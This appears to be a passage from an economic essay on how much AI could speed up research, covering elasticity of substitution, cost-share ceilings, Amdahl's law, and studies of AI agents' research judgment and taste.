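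Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out that with a fixed supply of chips and σ below 1, better software could lead to explosive progress only if φ were above 1. They think so high a φ is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible at a lower φ.

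One estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies used much more of it per employee. σ is defined as how strongly the ratio of compute to labour responds to their relative price, so it seems easy to calculate from these data.

Estimates of σ depend on what counts as a unit of compute, which is hard to decide. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in price has caused a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest models have also become 100 times bigger, and researchers learn something useful only from experiments near that size. Each useful experiment then needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten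 times as much. Each researcher runs as many of these experiments as before. The ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't responded to the change in price, so σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu's results follow the same pattern. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Measured in experiments near the size of the largest models, it is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then varied the sample and the methods:

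| Data or method | σ using raw compute | σ using frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in relative price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate of 0.89 is an exception because it is below 1, which implies that compute and labour are complements even in the first model. It is only about one standard error from 1, but it shows that the conclusion can depend on how one calculates the price of compute.

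The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The employee numbers include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The weakest figure is the amount of compute used for research. Whitfill and Wu based it on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training that year. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, which is a large gap even though the sources may define the categories differently.

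An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. Nobody knows whether it did, and assuming that it did especially affects the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-size experiments that a company can run never changes in the data, so the estimate near zero comes entirely from changes in the number of employees.

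Neither model is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' AI models should not change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. A constant advantage like this would leave σ unchanged. But if AI researchers kept getting better at designing small tests, chips would be much less of a bottleneck than the second model implies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

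The problem of units also arises outside AI companies. Jones assigns a σ of 0.5 to Amdahl's law because the speed of a program is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. If the inputs are instead the amounts of work done on each part, the same program has a σ of 0, since it needs all its parts in fixed proportions. An estimate of σ therefore applies only when the inputs are measured the same way.

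### What the matrix test can show

Jones also offers an informal test that needs no dataset, which is to find an important research task that can now be done vastly better and check whether progress in the field exploded. If it didn't, σ is probably low, perhaps near 0.5. His main example is matrix inversion, which computers cut from a lifetime's work to a minute's without a matching speedup in economics.

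Harder questions could explain this without any bottleneck. Another weakness of the test is that its result depends on how important the task was in the first place. A working life of 40 years contains about five million working minutes, so the computer is roughly five million times faster. The table shows how much this speedup would raise research output for a fixed budget, depending on the task's initial share of that budget.

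| Initial cost share of the task | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 370% | 23% |

If inverting matrices took only 1% of economists' budgets, even a σ of 1 would produce a gain of 17%, which could easily go unnoticed over several decades. If it took 10%, the gain with a σ of 1 would look very different from the gain with a σ well below 1. Nobody knows the actual share, partly because economists ran smaller regressions when they had to do them by hand.

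The test is more persuasive when several tools give the same result. Jones also mentions telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers, which outperform human senses almost without limit, and AlphaFold, which hasn't by itself made drug development much faster. It would be a strange coincidence if every one of these tools had improved only a minor task. The examples make a σ well above 1 unlikely for most of science, but we can't tell from them whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

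### How far the estimates reach

None of these studies varied the amount of research work AI does. Ahmadpoor and Jones varied the people involved, the economy-wide studies covered machinery of all kinds, and Whitfill and Wu varied the price of compute and assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Jones argues that the same analytical principles apply to people and machines, and mathematically they do. But AI systems have different strengths from human colleagues, and they might make up for a scarce task in ways another person could not, for example by trying thousands of alternatives.

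The forecasts also extend far beyond the range of the data. If two inputs are equally important and one stays at 1 while the other rises to 2, output is 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and 1.41 when σ is 1, a 6% difference that noisy data could easily hide. When the second input reaches 1,000, the difference is almost sixteenfold. A study of ordinary variation between teams can therefore fit both values of σ about equally well, even though they lead to very different forecasts.

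The standard formula makes this worse by assuming, without strong reason, that σ is the same whatever the ratio of the inputs. Researchers might find it easy to replace the first half of their physical experiments with simulations but impossible to replace the last tenth. In that case σ would fall as simulation became cheaper, and an estimate from today's data would be too optimistic.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a partial way around the problem. To find out how much AI speeds up research now, one only needs to know how a small improvement in AI affects research output, and it may be possible to measure that without knowing the whole formula. This would help track the current pace, but it wouldn't show where the limit lies.

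How strictly a scarce task limits output also depends on how long a team has to adapt. In the first month of a shortage, the team has to use its existing methods, but over several years it can redesign them around the scarce task. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which farmers have always had to do, but which they did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A laboratory short of reviewers might similarly switch to methods whose results a computer can check.

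Researchers can quickly move some resources to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The other work may have been less valuable, however.

Redesign raises σ, but not necessarily above 1. The economy-wide estimates already include some of firms' ability to automate more tasks, and they are still mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. If an analyst uses an elasticity that includes further automation and then separately assumes that the automated share will rise, the forecast counts that automation twice. It is safer to use a σ for a fixed set of tasks and model the growth of the automated share explicitly.

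Experiments would produce better evidence than any of this. Jones proposes varying the inputs to individual tasks within benchmarks like PaperBench, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials. A trial could give some teams twice as many reviewers and others ten times as much AI coding, then compare how many projects each group finishes. It would have to last long enough for the teams to change their methods, or it would measure only the short-run σ.

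Until such results exist, 0.3 to 0.5 is a reasonable starting range for most fields. For AI research, where the evidence on compute conflicts, a careful estimate should also include values close to 0 and above 1.

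## Calculating the largest possible speed-up and the human share of costs

A one-line formula gives the largest possible speed-up from σ and one cost share. Benjamin Jones derived it for a laboratory that has a fixed budget, pays fixed prices for people and machines, and divides its money among tasks to produce the most research.

### From a cost share to a ceiling

Suppose that all tasks are equally important. Apart from a constant, the cheapest way to produce one unit of research then costs:

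unit cost = [sum over all tasks of (cost of the task)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, this is the sum of the tasks' costs, as in the hypothetical laboratory whose projects needed exactly one unit of each of seven tasks. At higher values of σ, the laboratory can save money by doing more of the cheap tasks and less of the expensive ones.

Each task's share of the budget equals its own term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Tasks with a combined cost share of s therefore contribute a fraction s of the sum. If machines become infinitely productive at those tasks, their cost falls to zero. With σ below 1, their terms also fall to zero, which leaves 1−s of the original sum. The same budget then buys more research by a factor of:

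ceiling = (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

In the laboratory where people keep one task in seven, s is 6/7. The formula gives 7 at σ = 0 and 49 at σ = 0.5, as before. It is easier to apply than the version by Aghion and colleagues because it needs a share of spending, whereas theirs needs a share of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti point out is hard to observe.

Jones works through several cases at σ = 0.5, starting from labour's two-thirds share of research spending, which leaves a cost share of 1/3 for everything else. If all the non-labour tasks became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. But that third of the budget also pays for buildings, materials and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, its cost share s is 1/6 and the largest possible speed-up is a factor of 1.44.

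When AI also takes over human tasks, the cost of those tasks is added to s. A quarter of the human work accounts for a sixth of the budget, so automating that quarter raises s from 1/3 to 1/2.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Cost share s | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 1/3 | 2.25 |
| All of the non-labour tasks and 25% of the human ones | 1/2 | 4 |
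| All of the non-labour tasks and 90% of the human ones | 14/15 | 225 |

The maximum speed-up of 225 requires infinitely productive telescopes, centrifuges and buildings as well as very capable AI. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks but half of the non-labour tasks stay as they are, 23% of the original costs remain and the maximum drops to 18. In that case, equipment causes most of the bottleneck.

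### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps and what else becomes limiting once intelligence is plentiful. Jones quotes him and calculates these returns for research. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by s%, where s is the machines' share of the budget as a fraction. At a share of one third, machines that are 10% more productive make research about 3% faster.

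As machines improve, further improvements speed up research less, because machines take a smaller share of the budget. After a hundredfold improvement at σ = 0.5, machines take less than 5% of the budget and research runs at 2.04 times its original speed. Another 10% improvement then raises research speed by about 0.5%.

Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. Jones asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, a target he chose because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. He assumes that machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget, and that σ is 0.5. Setting the ceiling to 10 gives the smallest share of human tasks that AI must take over, which is 53%. (Jones rounds it to about half.) Below that share, no improvement in the machines is enough. Above it, the improvement they need falls quickly:

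| Human tasks that AI takes over | How much more productive machines must become for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | impossible |
| 55% | about 1,000 times |
| 60% | about 116 times |
| 80% | about 11 times |
| 100% | 4.4 times |

Amodei has also described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. On Jones's assumptions, even an unlimited number of these systems could not speed up research tenfold if more than half of the human tasks had to happen away from a computer.

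The 53% threshold depends heavily on σ. It would be 85% at σ = 0, 70% at 0.3 and 30% at two thirds. Someone who thinks that AI can take over 60% of human research tasks could therefore expect a tenfold speed-up or rule it out, depending on the value of σ, which nobody has measured well.

### When the freed money can't buy more human work

Jones and Tonetti asked a similar question about the whole economy, and their formula gives a smaller answer. They assume that one set of tasks becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, so the amount of work going into every other task stays the same.

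In their model, output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of costs. When the output of the automated tasks becomes infinite, their terms vanish and 1−s of the sum remains. Output therefore rises by a factor of:

ceiling without reallocation = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

One of their examples is the automation of all cognitive work. Labour earns about two thirds of American income, and they assume that half of this pays for tasks people could do remotely at a computer, so s is 1/3. Infinite productivity at those tasks raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20% at their preferred value of 0.3. For software, which is about 2% of the economy, the gain at σ = 0.5 is also about 2%.

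With the same s of 1/3 and σ of 0.5, Benjamin Jones gets 2.25. The two formulas always differ by a factor of 1/(1−s), which here is 1.5. The laboratory in his model no longer pays for the automated tasks, so it spends its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which used to get only 1−s of it. Each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much work as before, which raises output by the same further factor because in both models doubling every input doubles output.

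| Cost share s | Reallocation | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | no | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | yes | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 0.9 | no | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | yes | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | no | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |

At s = 0.9, whether money can be reallocated changes the largest possible speed-up by a factor of ten, as much as changing σ from 0 to 0.5 does. Two forecasters who agree about AI's abilities and about σ could still disagree about whether research could speed up 27-fold or less than threefold.

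Reality will usually be somewhere in between. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimated that people could do about 34% of American job tasks remotely. He calculated that if AI did all of this work, σ were 0.5 and half the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the economy would roughly double. The two formulas give 1.5 if none of the workers move and 2.3 if all of them do. (Barnett regards 0.5 as pessimistic and thinks σ is probably well above 1, in which case there is no ceiling.)

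The table also shows that the last few per cent of costs have a large effect on the ceiling. At σ = 0.3 with reallocation, raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the ceiling from 27 to 72. When people's share of costs is small, an error in measuring it can matter more than a large error in predicting how good AI will become. Jones expects fields to differ for this reason. Thinking makes up nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics and software design, so s could be close to 1, while in drug development and particle physics much of the money goes to experiments.

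The ceilings also assume infinitely productive machines, and higher ceilings are harder to approach. If machines become 100 times as productive at tasks with a cost share of 0.9, a laboratory that can reallocate its budget speeds up by a factor of 9.2 at σ = 0, where the ceiling is 10. The factor is 17 at σ = 0.3, where the ceiling is 27, and 28 at σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 100.

### Amdahl's law

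If the part of a program that takes up a fraction p of its running time becomes k times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole program as 1/((1−p) + p/k). However large k is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1−p), so speeding up a part that takes 90% of the running time can never make the program more than ten times as fast.

At σ = 0, the formula with reallocation becomes Amdahl's law with money in place of time, since every second saved on one step of a program is available for the other steps. The formula without reallocation gives the same maximum speed-up at σ = 0.5, the value Jones assigns to Amdahl's law.

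It's easy to combine these two versions by mistake. Putting Jones's 0.5 into the formula that allows reallocation would give the 90% program a ceiling of 100, the square of the correct value, 10.

### Whether people would take most of the budget

Jones's model also shows how a laboratory would split its budget between people and machines. If machines do a share β of the tasks and are C times as cost-effective at them as people would be, then:

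people's share of the budget = 1 / (1 + [β/(1−β)] × C^(−(1−σ)))

With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, this becomes 1/(1 + 9/√C). The table shows people's share of costs alongside the speed-up over a laboratory where people do everything.

| Machines' cost advantage | People's share of the budget | Speed-up over an all-human laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 53% | 28 |
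| 10,000 | 92% | 84 |
| unlimited | 100% | 100 |

So people would account for more than half of the costs only once machines were more than 81 times as cost-effective. A lower σ reduces this threshold. At σ = 0.3, people account for 74% of the budget when machines are 100 times as cost-effective.

Here the same fall in machine costs produces both the large speed-up and the large human share of costs, although people often treat a large human share as evidence that AI has not done much for research. The laboratory that spends 92% of its budget on people works 84 times as fast as one with no machines. It employs almost as many people as the laboratory with no machines, but they all work on a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets about nine times as much human work.

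Bottlenecks are good for researchers' pay. In *AI in Research & Development*, an online talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks save labor", because the money goes to whatever is still hard to do. He added that they can also slow growth.

A high human share does show that better machines at the same tasks would add little more. In the laboratory where people account for 92% of the budget, s is now only 8%, so better machines could speed up research by a further factor of at most 1.19. An analyst who used the original 90% would conclude that a further hundredfold speed-up was possible, when most of it had already happened. The cost share in the formula has to come from the same date as the pace of research used as the baseline.

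### Scarce people and rising wages

The ceiling with reallocation assumes that a laboratory can hire as many able people as it wants at the old wage. Jones notes that this assumption fits best where bottlenecks are strong, since AI would otherwise change prices across the whole economy. Even then, it fails when every laboratory in a field bids for the same few specialists.

If the number of researchers is fixed, laboratories with spare money can only bid up their pay. At s = 0.9, pay rises tenfold, the whole budget buys the same amount of human work as before, and the ceiling at σ = 0.3 falls from 27 to 2.7. The formula without reallocation therefore describes a field in which money can't attract more researchers. If 10% higher pay instead brings in about 10% more work, pay and human work both rise by a factor of 3.2, and the ceiling is about 8.5.

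Wages might also rise for reasons outside research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in occupations that AI doesn't directly affect, such as construction, end up 34% higher than without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower. If a field's remaining tasks were mostly manual and its labour costs rose by 34%, every ceiling with reallocation would fall by a quarter, for example from 4 to 3. But research budgets might also grow, since the economy in this scenario is 32% larger.

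The opposite can also happen if people get better at the tasks they keep. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. He also suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, so that better AI makes the people more productive. Once the other tasks are free, doubling what people get done in the human-held tasks doubles the ceiling, whatever the value of σ. An AI assistant that halves the time a reviewer needs could therefore speed up research more than another thousandfold improvement in automated coding.

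### Waiting time

The formulas are based on costs, so they leave out delays that cost little. Suppose AI can do the tasks that account for 99% of a project's costs and nine of its twelve months, and the other three months are spent waiting for approval. At σ = 0, the cost formula gives a ceiling of 100, but if each project builds on the result of the last, the research can go at most four times as fast. For sequential work, an analyst should also use Amdahl's law to calculate the ceiling from shares of elapsed time, and take the lower of the two results.

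### Changes in the tasks and in σ

A ceiling on the speed-up applies to a fixed set of automated tasks, but historically that set has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened to American business if the set had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines improved as they actually did. At σ = 0.3, at least 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising.

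The exact figure is sensitive to the choice of σ and to ChatGPT's judgments about when each task became automated. At σ = 0.1, the minimum loss is 57%. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the measured gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no gap from which to calculate a loss. Still, the direction of the estimate agrees with Jones's results for research.

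Some critics expect the set to grow so fast that human bottlenecks won't matter for long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. It still predicts that limits such as energy will remain. If so, σ would still matter, and energy's cost share would replace the human cost share in the formulas.

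σ may also change as one kind of work becomes abundant. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to the Epoch AI analysis, gives an example with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Both need remote and in-person work in almost fixed proportions, but accountants need more remote work. Customers switch easily between accounting and bricklaying, so they buy more accounting when remote work gets cheaper. The economy as a whole starts with a σ of about 10, which would rule out a ceiling on output if it stayed constant. But σ falls as remote work becomes abundant, because even accountants need some in-person work, and output stops rising at about 2.3 times its starting level.

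A research field that responded to cheap AI by moving from laboratory studies to computational ones could follow the same path.

### From faster research to economic growth

Even a large speed-up in many fields might raise economic growth much less, because the economy combines the results of different fields much as a project combines its tasks. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" problem. Weak links limit progress within each field, and then slow-moving fields limit growth in the whole economy.

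He gives health as an example. People depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them. A cure for heart disease would leave them exposed to cancer and dementia, so a much longer healthy life would require progress against many diseases at once.

A calculation for the economy shows how the second bottleneck develops. Suppose that research raises productivity by 2% a year in every industry and that half the industries, by spending, then speed up to 20%. If σ between the industries' products is 0.5, the growth rate of the whole economy changes as follows:

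| Years after the speed-up | Share of spending on the fast half | Growth in overall productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 29% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 1% | 2.2% |

The fast industries keep improving at 20%, but their products become so cheap that people spend hardly anything on them. Computers have followed a similar path. In his San Francisco talk, Jones said the number of calculations a dollar can buy has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while overall productivity has roughly tripled.

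Korinek and colleagues estimate that by 2030, AI's effect on research will raise labour productivity by well under 1% in all three of their scenarios, including the extreme one. The effect is small partly because physical tasks still hold research back and partly because new ideas take years to accumulate. The researchers think the estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

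AI would therefore have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields to accelerate economic growth tenfold. But much smaller accelerations would still matter. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year, roughly the pace since 1870, with growth of 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast, the same speed-up as in his most restrictive case. Over 150 years, growth of 1.8% multiplies living standards by about 15, and growth of 2.6% by about 50. With φ below 1, however, a single improvement in AI would not keep growth at 2.6% for that long.

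## Judgment and the choice of goals

Every ceiling on the speedup depends on which tasks stay with people. The usual candidate is judgment, which means deciding what to study, which results to trust and when to stop. Researchers often call this research taste. Some people think it is the most important scarce input. Others reply that it takes up so little of the working day that each researcher can now direct far more work, or that AI systems will learn it as they learned to write code.

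### Why sparse data might favour people

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give the fullest argument that people will remain indispensable. They define judgment as the ability to discern and evaluate what actual and possible states of the world mean, in practice and for our values. They argue that an AI system trained on many examples is good at filling the gaps between them. It is well suited to finding a molecule that binds to a protein, because there are too many molecules to test, success is easy to define, and plenty of data exist. But there may be no similar cases to learn from when an experiment contradicts every known theory, so the system is poorly suited to guessing why.

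One of their examples is the metal-organic framework, a new kind of porous material. The chemist Richard Robson based the idea on an analogy with the structure of diamond and on the attraction between metal ions and molecules. Most chemists at the time would have expected a tangled mess, but he got a regular crystal full of cavities and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. His idea opened up a vast number of possible materials. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech have since used 40 million simulations to build a model for finding those that capture carbon dioxide. Critics doubted that its candidates would bind the gas well, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more".

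In this one case, a person supplied the idea long before today's AI existed, which doesn't show that an AI system couldn't have supplied it. Agrawal and colleagues state their assumption that judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually match human judgment.

Agrawal and colleagues also report some evidence against their own assumption. The ARC puzzles give only a few examples of a hidden rule, so they test reasoning from very little data. In early 2024 top models struggled to exceed 9%, and by the end of that year a specialised system scored 87.5%. On a harder version, scores rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, close to the 60% that an individual person scores. Sparse data alone therefore no longer looks like much of a barrier. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to persist across the wide range of fields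 where people use judgment. That may be right, since, unlike a puzzle, the question of which disease to study has no correct answer.

Judgment also has a weaker role in their formula than in their prose. Like the one in Oettl's talk, the formula multiplies the productivity of four stages, so slow progress in judgment would not cap the gains from the others. It would do so only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between judgment and the other tasks were below 1, and they do not estimate it.

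### Scientists who can use AI and scientists who can't

Agrawal and colleagues model another human limit, the share of scientists who are experts in using AI as well as in their own field. In their model, only these AI-experts can use AI, and it helps with a limited range of tasks. Their main result is that widening this range, as happens when the technology improves, raises productivity more when AI-experts make up a larger share of scientists.

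To see why, suppose that σ between tasks is 1, that AI makes an expert ten times as productive at the tasks it suits, and that the share of such tasks rises from 10% to 20%. Research output then rises by 26% if one scientist in five is an AI-expert, but by only 20% if one in ten is, because the same few experts have to cover twice as many tasks.

Oettl offers preliminary evidence from 2018, when Google released BERT, an early language model. Among subfields of the social sciences and humanities, those that already had more AI experts pulled further ahead in their share of AI experts. The comparison doesn't measure how much research the subfields produced.

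The scarce input in this model is skill with AI, which universities and companies can teach, so this limit is much easier to relieve than a Baumol bottleneck. A related model by the same economists is more worrying. If AI helps only the few people who can frame a good hypothesis, others may leave that work, which would worsen the bottleneck in an already thinly staffed task.

### What agents achieve when people set the goal

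AI companies have tested how far AI agents get once a person has chosen the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score measured how far the training raised the strong model from its weak supervisor's performance (0%) toward the performance it would have reached by training on correct answers (100%).

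According to Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reports that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and could submit their results for scoring. Together they worked 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days. They were also far cheaper per hour, at $22.

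People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The test models had only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. A method that closes the gap on those models may depend on their quirks, and an agent that sees only the score has little reason to notice.

People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* compares these agents with a group that all received the same general prompt. The second group did substantially worse because its members soon settled on one family of methods. The small human contribution therefore made a large difference, though a simple program that assigned each agent a different family of methods might work as well.

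A later experiment addressed part of the transfer problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier-scale model, within 60 hours. The released version, which went through the company's usual training, closed 72%. But the agents again tended to converge on similar approaches. For sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique.

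Scientists who use AI may also narrow their choice of topics. Oettl cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so AI may not fully explain these results.

The best measurement of taste within a fixed problem comes from a newer paper, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* separated taste from coding skill by having the tested model only propose experiments and interpret results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for every model and for 24 human experts. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one chip. The paper measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert's score on each task.

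Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't invent. A limit of about a week and one chip seems to favor good combinations of known methods, whether people or models propose them.

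The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Choosing the next step

Research involves many small decisions between choosing a problem and reaching a result. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test of how well models make these decisions. The company searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March for moments when the researcher took a detour, and found 129. It showed models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. For the best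 model of November 2025, its step was judged better 51% of the time, and for the best model of April 2026, 64%.

Comparing a model with a researcher only at moments when the researcher chose badly favours the model. Suppose the two are equally good and each chooses badly a quarter of the time, independently. The model will have chosen well in 75% of the moments compared, so it would appear much better than the researcher.

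Anthropic acknowledged the problem and also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20% of those comparisons. Roughly, a model that wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for good researchers.

The change over time is better evidence, because all the models faced the same 129 moments. The later model won about 17 more of them than the earlier one, which suggests real improvement in five months. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess whether they would have worked. The researchers had also set the goal of each investigation beforehand.

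### When no score says who is right

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of AI use, plus chips for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

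The two agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own early ideas, but the agents failed at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, based on small tests that could not have settled the question. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

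Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. On Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. But models may do worse without a score to work toward. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rules on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

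*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can choose their own experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, and a separate agent attempted all of them. AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also extended the original paper in a non-obvious way, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction.

Each agent also ranked its five proposals before the experiments ran. The judges valued its top-ranked proposal most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the proposal the agent had written down first did about as well, so the ranking is not clear evidence of taste.

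Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent, so a laboratory could run all five, and ranking them poorly would matter little. Poor ranking matters a great deal when one experiment occupies thousands of chips for a month. Cheap experiments can therefore replace some judgment about which option is better, but only where the results show this clearly, and they can't replace judgment about which questions are worth asking.

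Companies still leave the larger choices to people. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents at OpenAI produced in August 2026. That fraction probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a one-sentence decision can require thousands of lines of code. It also reflects what researchers ask agents to do, which may be less than the agents could do. Kanke cites an assessment that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. It found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

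People also steer agents during the work. They stepped in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company doesn't distinguish a ten-second clarification from an hour spent rescuing a failed approach, though the time people spend intervening determines how much work one person can direct.

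### How much work one person can steer

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquires good taste. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. It estimates that setting direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If people concentrate on that and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more work than before.

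Suppose steering takes 5% of a researcher's time and the rest of the work no longer takes any. The researcher can then spend the whole day steering and direct at most 20 times as much work. At 1% the limit would be 100 times, and at 9% it would be about 11 times. Anthropic gives no measurement behind its fraction, so the argument supports a large speed-up but not a specific figure. Interventions also count as steering. If they take another 5% of the original working time, the limit falls from 20 times to 10.

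The limit also falls if choices get harder as options multiply. A researcher with one project only has to decide what to do next, but one with 20 must also remember what each is for, compare them and decide which to drop. The table shows the effect if each doubling of the number of projects increases the steering time per project by a fixed percentage.

| Extra steering time per project for each doubling of the workload | Most work one person can direct |
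|---|---|
| none | 20 times |
| 10% | 14 times |
| 25% | 10 times |
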